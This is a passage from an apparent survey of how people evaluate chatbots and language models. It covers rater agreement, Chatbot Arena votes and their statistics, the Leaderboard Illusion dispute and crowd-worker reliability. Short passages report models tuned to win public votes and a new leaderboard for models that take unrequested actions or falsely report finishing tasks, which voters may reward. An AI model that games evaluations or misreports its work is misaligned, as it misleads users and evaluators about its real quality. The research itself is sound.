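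The researchers checked how well each outside judgement predicted the overall quality the student had reported after the conversation. Behaviour labels generally predicted it better than ratings of similar criteria did, and choices between conversations predicted it worst. The most informative labels concerned empathy, relevance, contradictions, repetition and errors of common sense.

They also counted how many of the six possible pairs of chatbots differed significantly on each judgement at the 5% level, using 32 conversations per chatbot. The table gives the average over each protocol's criteria or labels.

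| Protocol | Pairs told apart, out of 6 | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| Rating each conversation | 2.3 | 2.8 minutes |
| Rating each reply | 3.3 | 19.9 minutes |
| Choosing between conversations | 0.8 | 4.4 minutes per pair |
| Behaviour labels, all 16 | 3.3 | 25.6 minutes |

By this measure, the behaviour labels were no more sensitive on average than ratings of single replies. The researchers recommended a smaller set of labels, which takes 15.2 minutes to apply. That is quicker than rating each reply but more than five times as long as rating the whole conversation once.

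A label that separates chatbots well may not measure anything users care about. Correct use of facts separated five of the six pairs but was a poor predictor of quality. Common-sense errors were among the best predictors but separated only two pairs, probably because all four chatbots made them at similar rates (in about 15% to 20% of replies).

Choosing between conversations worked much less well here than in Smith and colleagues' study. This may be partly because Smith and colleagues had ten times as many choices for each comparison, 324 on average, and each choice carries little information because it records only which conversation was better. Annotators here also had to compare conversations of 30 turns, rather than the 12 in the earlier study. For overall quality, Finch and colleagues recommend the cheapest option, a single rating of each conversation, with behaviour labels added to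 find specific weaknesses.

### Participants and outside readers

Participants' own ratings can be very generous. Liang, Zou and Yu (2020), in *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings*, studied 3,608 conversations about films between Amazon Alexa customers and Gunrock, the chatbot that won Amazon's 2018 competition. Alexa then asked customers how likely they were to talk to the chatbot again, on a scale from 1 to 5. Of the answers, 44% were a 5. An expert read 50 of the conversations rated 5 and gave 27 of them a 4 or less.

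Two researchers then read about 400 pairs of these conversations and chose the one in each pair that would make them more likely to come back as a user. They agreed closely with each other (kappa 0.83), but their choices contradicted the customers' ratings for about a third of the pairs.

| Gap between the two customers' ratings | Pairs where the researchers disagreed with the ratings |
|---|---|
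| 1 point | 45% |
| 2 points | 38% |
| 3 points | 22% |
| 4 points | 16% |

If the ratings were meaningless, the researchers would disagree with them half the time, so a one-point gap barely predicted which conversation they would prefer. Liang and colleagues treat the researchers' choices as correct and the ratings as noisy. The two ratings in a pair came from different customers, who may not have been equally strict, and this would explain part of the noise. But a high rating from a customer who enjoyed a clumsy conversation isn't an error. The researchers' high agreement shows that they had similar ideas of a good conversation, and one of them had worked on an Alexa competition team for more than a year.

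In their follow-up study, Finch and colleagues compared the ratings that the 46 students gave their own conversations with ratings of the same conversations by three outside groups: 32 crowd workers, eight other students and three chatbot developers. For overall quality, alpha was 0.23 between participants and crowd workers, and 0.28 between participants and outside students. It was only 0.29 between two crowd workers, so having taken part in the conversation seems to account for little of the disagreement.

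Comparisons between chatbots depended much less on who judged. Replacing one group of raters with another rarely changed the measured difference between two chatbots by more than 0.2 standard deviations, unless one of the groups was the developers. The three developers saw larger differences between chatbots than anyone else did. Finch and colleagues advise against using developers to find out what ordinary users would think. Raters' choices between conversations varied more from group to group than their ratings did.

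Amazon's data from an earlier Alexa competition show a similar contrast. According to a report cited by Finch and colleagues, customers' average ratings of 15 chatbots had a correlation of 0.93 with those of Amazon employees, but the employees' scores were about 20% lower.

### Repeatable rankings from inconsistent ratings

Ji and colleagues showed that participants' ratings can produce a very stable ranking if researchers filter and adjust them. The team included Yvette Graham, whose work on continuous scales had led to Direct Assessment in translation, and the protocol applies similar ideas to dialogue:

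1. A crowd worker picks a topic and has six conversations, each with at least ten messages from the worker. Five are with chatbots under test, and one is with a deliberately bad chatbot that gives random replies with some of the words swapped. The worker doesn't know which is which.
2. After each conversation, the worker rates seven statements, such as "The conversation with the chatbot was interesting", from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree).
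3. The researchers discard workers who didn't rate the bad chatbot significantly lower than the others.
4. They standardise each remaining worker's scores, as in Direct Assessment.
5. They average the standardised scores for each chatbot.

The check in step 3 suits live conversation because it doesn't need correct answers prepared in advance. A worker who gives everything a high score fails, but one who gives every normal chatbot a low score can still pass by scoring the bad one even lower. The check removed 31% of workers in the first run of the experiment and 44% in the second.

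The two runs covered the same ten chatbots, and their overall scores correlated at 0.969. For single criteria, the correlation ranged from 0.65 for how robotic the chatbot seemed to 0.96 for fluency. A third run, in which workers had to discuss a set topic, correlated at 0.984 with the first, so letting workers choose the topic hadn't distorted the ranking.

This is compatible with low agreement on single conversations because each chatbot's score in the first run was an average over about 107 of them, which cancels out most of the random error. If r is the correlation between the scores of two single conversations with the same chatbot, the expected correlation between averages of n conversations is

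nr / (1 + (n − 1)r).

With r = 0.25 and n = 100, this gives 25 / 25.75, or 0.97. The average of a hundred conversations can therefore be a very good guide to a chatbot's quality even when a single conversation is a poor one, unless most workers share a bias.

A correlation of 0.969 is also less decisive than it sounds, because the ten chatbots ranged from an old type of neural network to much stronger models, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. When Ji and colleagues tested each pair of chatbots for a significant difference at the 5% level, the two runs led to different conclusions for 18% of the pairs. Repeat runs are most likely to disagree when a new system is compared with a close rival, which is the comparison researchers usually want to make.

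### Current assistants

Recent studies are mostly about assistants built on large language models, which people use to complete tasks. In *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025), 107 crowd workers had 909 conversations with nine such models, either to solve a maths problem or to write a document, and then rated the assistant from 1 to 10. When two workers happened to have the same assistant and the same document topic, their ratings differed in 79% of cases, and by more than one point in 42%. For pairs with the same assistant and maths problem, the figures were 85% and 56%.

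Much of this may reflect workers' different experiences with the same assistant rather than disagreement about quality. In 35% of the maths pairs, only one of the two workers reached the right answer, so the assistant had been more useful to that worker. More careful judges wouldn't remove that difference. There were only 34 maths pairs, however, so the percentages are rough.

Dou and colleagues also tested whether a language model could replace the user, at less than 3% of the cost. The simulated user talked to the assistant, and another model rated the conversation. The researchers grouped conversations by assistant and by difficulty or document type, which gave 27 average scores per task. The rank correlation with human ratings was 0.61 for maths and 0.55 for documents. It rose to 0.77 and 0.70 when the simulated user had a profile of a real user's knowledge, preferences and writing style.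 But the profiles came from the same conversations that the simulation was meant to reproduce, so the method still requires recording real users first.

As assistants improve, some older evaluation questions no longer distinguish between them. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, had professional writers compose 800 conversations, then had language models write alternative replies. Five outside annotators judged each reply on how closely its content and style matched the writer's version, and on whether it was a reasonable continuation. They answered the last question yes or no, because annotators in a pilot had struggled to say which of two reasonable replies was more reasonable. Every model scored well above 80% on this question, and only randomly chosen replies did badly. Subasic and colleagues now treat the question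 as a basic check.

The questions about content and style separate the models better, but they bring back the problem of relying on a single reference. In one example, a customer wants help choosing a car. The writer suggests test-driving a popular truck, while the model asks about budget, passengers and intended use. An annotator gave the model the lowest score for content, although many customers would find its questions more useful. Subasic and colleagues argue that their conversations leave less room for such differences, because GPT-4o, when asked twice, gave replies with similar content 93% of the time, compared with 74% for open-ended questions. But one model's consistency doesn't show that people would all reply as the writer did. The average kappa between annotators was 0.33, and all five gave the same answer only about a quarter of the time.

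Agreement is higher in several recent studies with narrower questions. In *MP-Bench* (2026), three people judged from transcripts whether a voice assistant had behaved appropriately in a group discussion, and their agreement had an alpha of 0.75. In *Ask or Answer* (2026), three annotators practised on ten examples before rating replies to people with mistaken beliefs about health. Their agreement was between 0.63 and 0.78 on Scott's pi, which is similar to kappa. In *MSI-Bench* (2026), crowd workers marked whether a voice assistant's replies met specific requirements, and agreed with each other with a kappa of 0.56. An LLM judge agreed with them more closely (0.63), but the workers had seen the judge's written evidence before answering, which could have swayed them towards its verdicts.

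Judges often agree most easily on whether the assistant completed the task, but that doesn't replace a judgement of the conversation. In *ToolTurns* (2026), which covers assistants that use other software on a user's behalf, kappa between people and an LLM judge was 0.68 for task success and 0.53 for five aspects of dialogue quality. The two kinds of score ranked the assistants very differently, with a correlation of only 0.23, so an assistant that was good at conversation was not much more likely to complete the task.

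## What do public votes between chatbots measure?

Arena, a public website formerly called Chatbot Arena, lets anyone judge chatbots on any grounds, whereas in most studies of dialogue, researchers choose the annotators and tell them what to judge. The site began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. Visitors had submitted more than 10 million judgements by June 2026, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026).

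Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, describe the protocol:

1. A visitor writes a prompt on any subject.
2. The site picks two language models and shows their replies side by side without naming them.
3. The visitor can continue the conversation with both models.
4. The visitor votes that one reply is better, that they tie, or that both are bad.
5. The site reveals the models' names.

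In pairwise protocols for dialogue research, annotators also choose between two systems, but they usually answer a specific question, such as which speaker they would prefer for a long conversation. Arena gives voters no such question because Chiang and colleagues thought it too difficult to get so many people to apply the same criteria. One visitor may vote for the more accurate reply and another for the friendlier one, and the site records both votes in the same way.

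The prompts aren't fixed either, so Arena gets a variety of real requests that a research team would struggle to invent. Each voter also knows what they wanted from the reply. But the operators identify voters only by network address, and Chiang and colleagues expected most of them to be hobbyists and researchers who enjoy trying new models. Early conversations averaged 1.3 turns, so most votes concerned a single reply.

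### From votes to ratings

A plain win rate would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives each competitor one number for its strength. If models A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the probability that A wins is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

A computer finds the ratings that best fit all the recorded votes. The 400 only sets the scale, so a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one.

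IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary on a Chinese technology site, gives the text ratings for 16 to 22 November 2026. Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1527, and Claude Fable 5.2 was seventh with 1503. The 24-point gap gives Gemini an expected win rate against Claude of 1 / (1 + 10^(−24/400)), or about 53%. The last column below gives the same calculation for other models.

| Place | Model | Rating | Votes | Expected win rate of first place against it |
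|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1527 ± 10 | 4,262 | – |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | 1520 ± 5 | 27,193 | 51% |
| 7 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 1503 ± 9 | 5,216 | 53% |
| 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 1501 ± 4 | 64,074 | 54% |
| 22 | Kimi K3 | 1488 ± 4 | 44,364 | 56% |

Visitors comparing the first- and tenth-ranked models would prefer the tenth almost half the time. Only two points separated the seventh-ranked model from the tenth, well within the margins of error.

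One number per model also hides differences between tasks. Suppose model A wins 70% of coding prompts against B but only 40% of other prompts. A wins 46% overall if a fifth of the prompts are about coding and 55% if half are, so the mix of prompts determines which model ranks higher, even if neither model changes. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the mix on Arena has shifted, with the share of prompts in languages other than English rising from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025.

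This matters most for models that the operators have retired, because their ratings are based on older prompts. Singh and colleagues simulated four models competing while the mix of tasks changed, and found that retiring one of them halfway through altered the final ranking.

### Voters and experts

In 2024, Chiang and colleagues checked votes from battles between GPT-4-Turbo, then a leading model, and two weaker ones. Two graduate students judged the same replies without knowing which model had written them. They checked facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each battle.

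| GPT-4-Turbo's opponent | Voters agree with expert 1 | Voters agree with expert 2 | Experts agree with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 72.8% | 77.8% | 89.8% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 73.8% | 83.1% | 79.4% |

Chiang and colleagues call this agreement high. They attribute most of the disagreement between voters and experts to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors.

The percentages aren't corrected for chance, however, and GPT-4-Turbo usually won. Expert 1 gave it a win rate of 89.4% against Llama-2-13B. Someone who always voted for GPT-4-Turbo would therefore have agreed with this expert about 89% of the time, compared with 72.8% for the real voters. Always voting for GPT-4-Turbo would also have produced higher agreement than the real votes did in the other three comparisons between voters and experts. If ties are ignored, kappa between voters and experts ranges from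 slightly below 0 to about 0.4.

The voters still picked the right winner overall, giving GPT-4-Turbo 81% of wins against Llama-2-13B and 76% against GPT-3.5-Turbo. As in translation, averaging can identify the better system even when single judgements are unreliable. But the gaps between these models were large, so the test provides little evidence about whether votes can separate the closely matched models at the top of today's leaderboard.

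### Length and formatting

In 2024 many users wondered why GPT-4o-mini, a small model, ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude models so low. Arena's operators suspected that voters were rewarding long replies with headings, bold text and lists. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, adjusted for this by adding style to the Bradley-Terry calculation. With length alone, it becomes

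log-odds that A wins = (strength of A − strength of B) + c × (L_A − L_B)/(L_A + L_B),

where L is the length of each reply and c is the effect of length, which the computer estimates from the votes along with the strengths. Dividing by the total length makes the difference relative. A reply of 40 tokens against one of 20 counts as a difference of 0.33, while 520 against 500 counts as only 0.02. The full version has similar terms for headings, bold text and lists.

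With the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. On a set of hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place. Length had by far the largest effect of the four features. The operators later extended the method to emoji and emotional tone, as Chen, Chiang and colleagues describe in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*

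The adjusted ranking doesn't measure substance alone. Some long replies win because they explain their reasoning, and the calculation can credit those wins to length. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and hope to run randomised trials to measure the effects of length and formatting. The adjustment also omits some things that sway voters, such as an assertive tone, which can make annotators miss errors even when asked to look for them.

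Developers can also build models to suit voters. In April 2025 Meta submitted an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model to a public voting site. The site's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025), and then added the version that Meta had released to the public.

### The *Leaderboard Illusion* dispute

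Singh and colleagues analysed 243 models and two million battles, and accused Arena of favouring a few large companies. Most of the team worked at Cohere, which also enters models on the leaderboard. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, Arena's operators, then called LMArena, disputed many of the team's claims.

Companies could privately test several unnamed versions of a model, see their scores, and publish only the best. Singh and colleagues counted 27 versions from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4. Scores depend partly on luck, so the best of many tends to be too high. To show the role of luck, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. They also ran a simulation but report its result inconsistently, as a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points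 from 20 versions in another.

LMArena replied that the simulation's spread of scores was arbitrary and that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped. It estimates that luck adds about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and that the gain disappears as new votes come in. This estimate is plausible, because the best of 50 random draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, and a margin of ±10 points suggests a standard deviation of about 5. An 11-point gain raises a model's expected win rate by less than two percentage points, but it would have lifted the tenth model in the November 2026 ranking to fourth.

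The two sides disagree more deeply about versions that really differ. Singh and colleagues entered two versions of another model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine other models ranked between them. The margins of error overlap here too, so luck may explain part of the difference. But if one version has a real advantage, new votes don't remove it. LMArena thinks it is good if testing helps a company find its best model. Singh and colleagues object that testing finds the version that suits Arena's voters, which may not be the best for other purposes. They also object that smaller developers didn't know they could do the same. LMArena says its policy had been public since March 2024 and applied to everyone.

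LMArena includes some companies' models in far more battles than others. On their busiest days, models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of battles, compared with 3.3% for the small company Reka. More battles make a rating more precise but don't in themselves raise it, though they do give a company more of the public's prompts to learn from. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data. LMArena says it shows the best models more often to improve the experience for visitors.

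The disagreement over open models' share is mostly about definitions. LMArena disputed the paper's figure of 8.8% and gave 40.9% instead. The 8.8% covers only fully open-source models. The paper reports another 29.7% for models whose weights are public but whose data or code may not be, for a total of about 39%.

Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model that differed only in how much of their training data came from Arena. The win rate against a Llama model on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% when Arena supplied 70% of the training data. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell slightly. LMArena points out that an LLM judge decided these wins, so they don't show how people would have voted. Still, the experiment shows that a model can improve on the kind of prompt used in Arena without improving more generally.

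Arena has since adopted some of the critics' recommendations. Under the rules in its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, a model tested before release has a preliminary score until enough new votes arrive. The site also keeps a public list of retired models. But companies can still test several versions privately and withdraw them. The critics wanted every score published, but Arena shares the results of these private tests only with the company.

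### Dishonest votes

Voting is free and anonymous, so someone with an interest in a model's rank could try to influence it. Chiang and colleagues tested an early version of a statistical check that compares each voter's choices with earlier votes on the same pairs of models. At its stricter setting, the check flagged 13 of 25 users who had entered repetitive or meaningless prompts, and 1 of 25 normal users. People who want to avoid detection would probably behave less obviously than these users.

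A few votes can affect rankings when ratings are close. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) cites a study by Huang and colleagues, which found that removing a handful of votes can change which model ranks first.

### Rising standards

Like other comparisons, Arena's ratings don't show whether any of the replies are good enough. The "both are bad" button comes closer to an absolute judgement, but its meaning has changed.

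Chen and colleagues analysed 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that hadn't changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. In 14 pairs that visitors judged often in both years, that share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. But among 2024 votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend.

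The share also rose among votes from the same network address, so new voters can't fully explain the rise. Chen and colleagues conclude that people expected more as AI improved. But prompts may have become harder in ways that the recorded language, topic and difficulty labels miss, and the data contain no prompt text to check this. Either way, a "both are bad" vote from 2023 isn't comparable with one from 2024, though preferences between two fixed models appear much more stable.

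### What the votes leave out

Arena now has separate leaderboards for different kinds of work, and they have different winners. In the November 2026 results from IT之家, Claude Fable 5.2 was seventh for text but first for building websites, where Gemini 4 Carbon came fourth. The website ratings are also further apart, with 81 points between first and tenth place. That gap gives the leader an expected win rate of 61% against tenth place, compared with 54% for text. Voters can probably see more of the difference between websites because they can open both and check whether the buttons work.

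People who ask a factual question often don't know the answer. If the models give different years for a bridge's opening, a visitor may vote for the more convincing reply without checking either. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive replies are to typical users on typical queries. This goes too far for tasks whose results voters can test or simply enjoy, such as a working program or a birthday poem, but it is a fair description of votes on facts that voters didn't check. Collecting more votes on such facts wouldn't remove the bias toward persuasive replies, because voters share it.

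Arena also sells detailed evaluations to the companies it ranks, which gives it a financial interest in good relations with them, but also in keeping its rankings credible. Its annualised revenue reached $100 million in June 2026. In October it added a leaderboard for alignment, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). The leaderboard covers whether models take actions nobody requested, attribute statements to the wrong source, or falsely report that they have finished a task. Visitors who believe a false report that a task is finished may well vote for the model that made it.

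## Do the question format and the choice of raters change the result?

Arena doesn't set criteria or select its judges, so its votes can't show how much either affects the result. To measure either effect, researchers have to keep the texts the same and change only the question or only the judges. Most experiments of this kind used systems far weaker than today's, so the results don't describe current systems, but they are still useful evidence about readers.

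### Ratings, magnitudes and rankings

In *RankME*, Novikova, Dušek and Rieser (2018) compared three question formats on sentences that three systems had written from lists of facts about restaurants. In the first, crowd workers rated each sentence on a six-point scale. In the second, magnitude estimation, they scored sentences relative to a reference sentence with a fixed score, so a sentence twice as good as a 100-point reference would get 200. In the third, RankME, they also gave relative scores, but ranked all the systems' sentences against one another.

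Three workers judged each sentence for informativeness (whether it gives all the useful facts), naturalness (whether a native speaker could have produced it) and overall quality. Some answered all three questions in one task, while others answered each question in a separate task. The table gives agreement as an intraclass correlation, first for the single task and then for the separate tasks.

| Format | Naturalness | Quality | Informativeness |
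|---|---|---|---|
| Six-point rating | 0.07 / 0.12 | 0.02 / 0.41 | 0.93 / 0.78 |
| Magnitude estimation | −0.03 / 0.27 | 0.22 / 0.60 | 0.59 / 0.79 |
| RankME | 0.11 / 0.42 | 0.10 / 0.68 | 0.72 / 0.82 |

When workers rated each criterion in a separate task, RankME produced the highest agreement on every criterion. For quality, though, separating the tasks raised agreement more than changing the question format did. The format affected agreement least for informativeness, which workers could check against the list of facts.

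The format had less effect on the order of the systems. For quality and informativeness, the same system came last in every format, and the formats differed only in whether they separated the top two. For naturalness, six-point ratings put one system below the others, while the two magnitude formats showed no significant differences.

Changing the question had a larger effect. One system came first when workers marked missing facts, and another when they marked added ones. The full contest these systems came from also used RankME, and *Findings of the E2E NLG Challenge* (2018) reports one clear winner for naturalness and a different one for quality. Systems that filled in fixed templates came last for naturalness, but no type of system dominated for quality.

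In best-worst scaling, annotators pick the best and worst text in each set. A system's score is usually the share of sets in which they picked its text as best minus the share in which they picked it as worst, so it runs from −1 to 1. In a set of four texts, these two choices settle the order of five of the six pairs, leaving only the middle two unranked. The method helps most when ratings bunch near the top of the scale, as Tang and colleagues found for faithfulness.

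Ratings and rankings can give different results even if annotators are perfectly consistent. Suppose system A beats system B by 5 points on seven texts out of ten and loses by 20 points on the other three. A wins 70% of the comparisons, but B's average is 2.5 points higher. B is the better choice for someone who needs to avoid bad failures. In Smith and colleagues' dialogue study, annotators favoured a large chatbot over its smaller version when they rated whole conversations, but not when they chose between single replies.

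Gillick and Liu (2010), in *Non-Expert Evaluation of Summarization Systems is Risky*, first asked crowd workers to compare pairs of summaries. Some workers were inconsistent, preferring the second summary to the first and the third to the second, but then the first to the third. A worker might do this by judging content in one pair and readability in the next. They then switched to ratings, which always produce an order but don't make a worker's criteria more consistent.

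### Why criteria leak into each other

Six-point ratings of naturalness and quality had a correlation of 0.54 when Novikova and colleagues put all three questions in one task, and −0.01 when they used separate tasks. A worker who has just read a clumsy sentence already has a low opinion of it, and it is easier to answer the next question from that opinion than to go back and check the facts.

Part of the correlation may arise simply because the same person gives both scores in a single task, so a generous worker raises both regardless of the sentence. The separate tasks also hid the list of facts from workers judging naturalness, so we can't tell from the experiment whether separating the tasks or hiding the list made the difference. Informativeness and quality became more closely correlated when the tasks were separated, probably because workers judging either one could see the facts.

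In a cleaner test, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023, *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*) had crowd workers check language models' responses for several kinds of error. Some of the responses had been written for a different prompt, which made them irrelevant but no less true. Workers correctly marked these down for relevance, but they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in them, even though they had been instructed to judge facts regardless of the request.

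A list of criteria can also change the overall score. Hosking and colleagues collected overall ratings from people who had checked for particular errors and from people who hadn't seen the list. The first group's ratings were more closely related to the errors in almost every case. Error Span Annotation deliberately uses this effect in translation evaluation. But a fault missing from the list may then count for less than it would with ordinary readers.

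A German study had results consistent with this. In *Assessing Quality of Experience in Natural Language Generation of German Text*, Pham, Manakhimova and colleagues (2026) had crowd workers rate translations and summaries on about 20 pairs of opposites, such as "precise" and "vague", with all the pairs for a text on the same page. The researchers then reduced these to eight pairs for each task, and a single underlying factor accounted for 53% of the variation in ratings of translations and 54% for summaries. That could partly reflect the choice of texts rather than leakage, because the researchers deliberately chose texts from good and bad systems, and a bad system often has several faults at once. The texts came from systems that predate current language models.

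Separate tasks are the obvious remedy, but they require several people to read each text, or one person to read it several times. This adds little work for a restaurant description, but for a summary of ten articles it could multiply the reading, which is the most time-consuming part.

### Crowd workers against experts

Gillick and Liu found that readability seems to have influenced crowd workers' ratings of overall quality. The workers judged eight systems from TAC's 2009 contest that NIST's experts had already scored. One was a baseline that used the opening of the most recent article, as at DUC in 2005. The experts ranked it first for linguistic quality but sixth for overall quality. The crowd workers ranked it first for both, with an overall score of 7.06 out of 10, just ahead of the experts' favourite at 7.03.

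Gillick and Liu conclude that non-experts are unlikely to reproduce an expert ranking of overall quality, but nearly all the difference between the crowd's ranking and the experts' comes from the baseline. It was the only system whose prose was much better than its content, and the crowd misjudged it badly. Without it, the two rankings differ only in the order of two neighbouring systems, which are just 0.04 points apart in the crowd's scores.

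The workers also had less information. They saw the topic and two human summaries but not the ten articles, and each judged only about five summaries on average. Among the workers, differences between judges explained 44% of the variation in scores, and differences between systems explained 5%. Among the experts, the figures were 28% and 13%. But when the same expert unknowingly judged two identical summaries, the overall scores matched only 53% of the time.

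*The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021) compared how crowd workers and three English teachers rated short stories. Reddit users wrote 200 of the stories, and GPT-2, a language model from 2019, wrote another 200 for the same prompts. Raters scored each story from 1 to 5. The ranges in the table come from three groups of crowd workers who judged the human-written stories on different days.

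| Raters | Coherence: human | Coherence: GPT-2 | Relevance to prompt: human | Relevance to prompt: GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd, one kind of story at a time | 3.92–4.11 | 3.82 | 3.46–3.71 | 3.44 |
| Crowd, both kinds side by side | 3.83 | 3.39 | 3.49 | 2.70 |
| Teachers, one kind at a time | 4.38 | 3.73 | 3.82 | 2.54 |

Crowd workers who saw only GPT-2's stories scored them almost as highly as other workers scored the human ones. When workers saw both stories for a prompt together, GPT-2's scores fell sharply while the human scores barely moved. Karpinska and colleagues attribute this to calibration, in that workers who see only incoherent stories become more generous than those who can compare them with a human story. In contrastive Error Span Annotation (ESA) for translation, showing a translation beside better ones had a much smaller effect on its score.

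Another possible explanation is that different people rated the two kinds of story in the crowd's first condition, so a lenient group could have hidden the gap. In the side-by-side condition, the same person rated both kinds. The teachers also rated both, a week apart, and still found a clear difference in coherence and relevance. Having the same people rate both kinds may therefore have mattered as much as showing the stories side by side.

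Many of the workers also read too fast. Across the experiments, workers who spent a median of less than 40 seconds per story supplied about 42% of the ratings. The teachers averaged 70 seconds on human stories and 87 on GPT-2's, and complained that they had to guess what the strange stories meant. They agreed quite well on the relevance of GPT-2's stories (alpha 0.54) but poorly on their coherence (0.17). Rating 200 stories cost $144 with crowd workers and $187.50 with teachers, a small saving given how noisy the crowd workers' ratings were.

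Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, asked crowd workers a different question, whether a person or a machine had written a given story, news article or recipe. The 780 participants judged five texts each. They were right 57.9% of the time when the machine-written texts came from GPT-2 and 49.9% when they came from its successor, GPT-3, compared with 50% for guessing. In the GPT-3 experiment, they judged about two thirds of the texts to be human.

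New groups of workers then received one of three kinds of short training. Accuracy rose to 52% with written advice on what to look for, to 53% with pairs of human and machine texts, and to 55% with three practice texts with the answers explained. Only the last improvement was significant, and even this wasn't significant for stories, news or recipes separately. Training also changed what people looked at. Without it, 47% of the sampled reasons concerned form, such as spelling and style, and 25% concerned content. After the practice texts, 33% concerned form and 50% concerned content.

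Even a careful reader may be unable to tell a machine's text from a person's if the two are equally good, so chance accuracy doesn't prove that these workers were poor judges of quality. The reasons they gave are more worrying, because workers cited spelling mistakes and formal language as evidence of both human and machine authorship. Anyone who reads mainly for grammar will miss the content errors that fluent models still make.

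Later studies of text by language models found similar results. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) cites one in which raters did only slightly better than chance and another in which people struggled to recognise machine-written text on social media. The findings on summaries and stories are still based on systems from 2009 and 2019, but Popov and colleagues' comparison of annotators for translation covers systems from 2024.

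### Confident wording hides errors

Errors of content are even harder to notice when a response sounds assertive. Hosking and colleagues gave language models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or assertively, as if they knew it well. Crowd workers then looked for factual errors and were told to check claims on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers checked a smaller sample themselves. The table leaves out responses that refused the request.

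| Instruction to the model | Factual errors found by crowd workers | Factual errors found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% of responses | 20.3% of responses |
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The two groups ranked the three styles in opposite orders. The researchers judged that cautious responses contained the fewest errors, apparently because they were shorter and made fewer claims, but the crowd workers thought they contained the most. Technical language didn't have this effect on the workers, whose error rates barely changed between simple and complex wording.

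The researchers' percentages are rough because they come from a sample of 300 responses divided among five writing styles. The researchers also knew what they were testing, and they acknowledge that their own annotations aren't strictly unbiased. Still, the workers weren't careless. They had perfect approval records and came from Prolific, a recruitment platform with a better reputation than Mechanical Turk. In an earlier part of the study, workers recruited the same way passed more than 97% of the attention checks.

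Asking for one overall score makes the problem worse. In that earlier part, refusing to answer lowered the score far more than a factual error did. Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality (0.68), though good answers may simply sound more assertive. The models date from 2023, and today's make fewer obvious mistakes, but a rare false statement in a fluent, confident answer is the kind of error these workers missed. Length and formatting similarly influence votes on Arena.

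### Where crowds can match experts

Crowd workers are not always worse than experts. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) traces the spread of crowdsourcing in language research to a 2008 study by Snow and colleagues, which showed that the combined judgements of several non-experts could match an expert's. The 2008 study's five tasks were narrow: recognising emotions, rating how similar two words are, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, putting events in order, and choosing which sense of a word a sentence uses.

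The closest equivalents in evaluating summaries are questions about one fact or one sentence. *Crowdsourcing Lightweight Pyramids* (2019), which introduced LitePyramid, argues that many small decisions about content are less subjective than one verdict on the whole summary. Crowd workers did well when Liu and colleagues had them check for single facts, and when Pagnoni and colleagues combined their labels for the type of error in a sentence. Broader questions are harder. Gehrmann and colleagues cite a 2020 study that recommended experts for judging a summary's usefulness and unnecessary repetition, but found crowd workers suitable for other criteria if researchers interpret the results carefully.

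Researchers usually screen workers by approval rate, the share of their past tasks that clients accepted. This is a weak filter because clients rarely reject anything. Karpinska and colleagues cite an estimate that 95% of workers have a rate of 98% or more. Even when they required a 99% approval rate and at least 10,000 accepted tasks, they would have had to discard 35% of the ratings as too hasty. *A Needle in a Haystack* (2022) also warns that a simple qualification filter isn't enough to select workers for judging summaries.

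A test on the task itself is more informative, and so is the time workers actually spend on each text. Raters probably need more practice than the three examples Clark and colleagues gave them. The teachers in Karpinska's study said they needed 10 to 20 stories to settle on a consistent standard, whereas most crowd workers rated only one or two.

### Workers who ask a chatbot

Crowd workers can now use a language model to do their tasks. In an early study, Veselovsky and colleagues (2023) estimated that 33% to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers did so when asked to write summaries. That task was unusually tempting to hand off, because a chatbot can write a summary in seconds.

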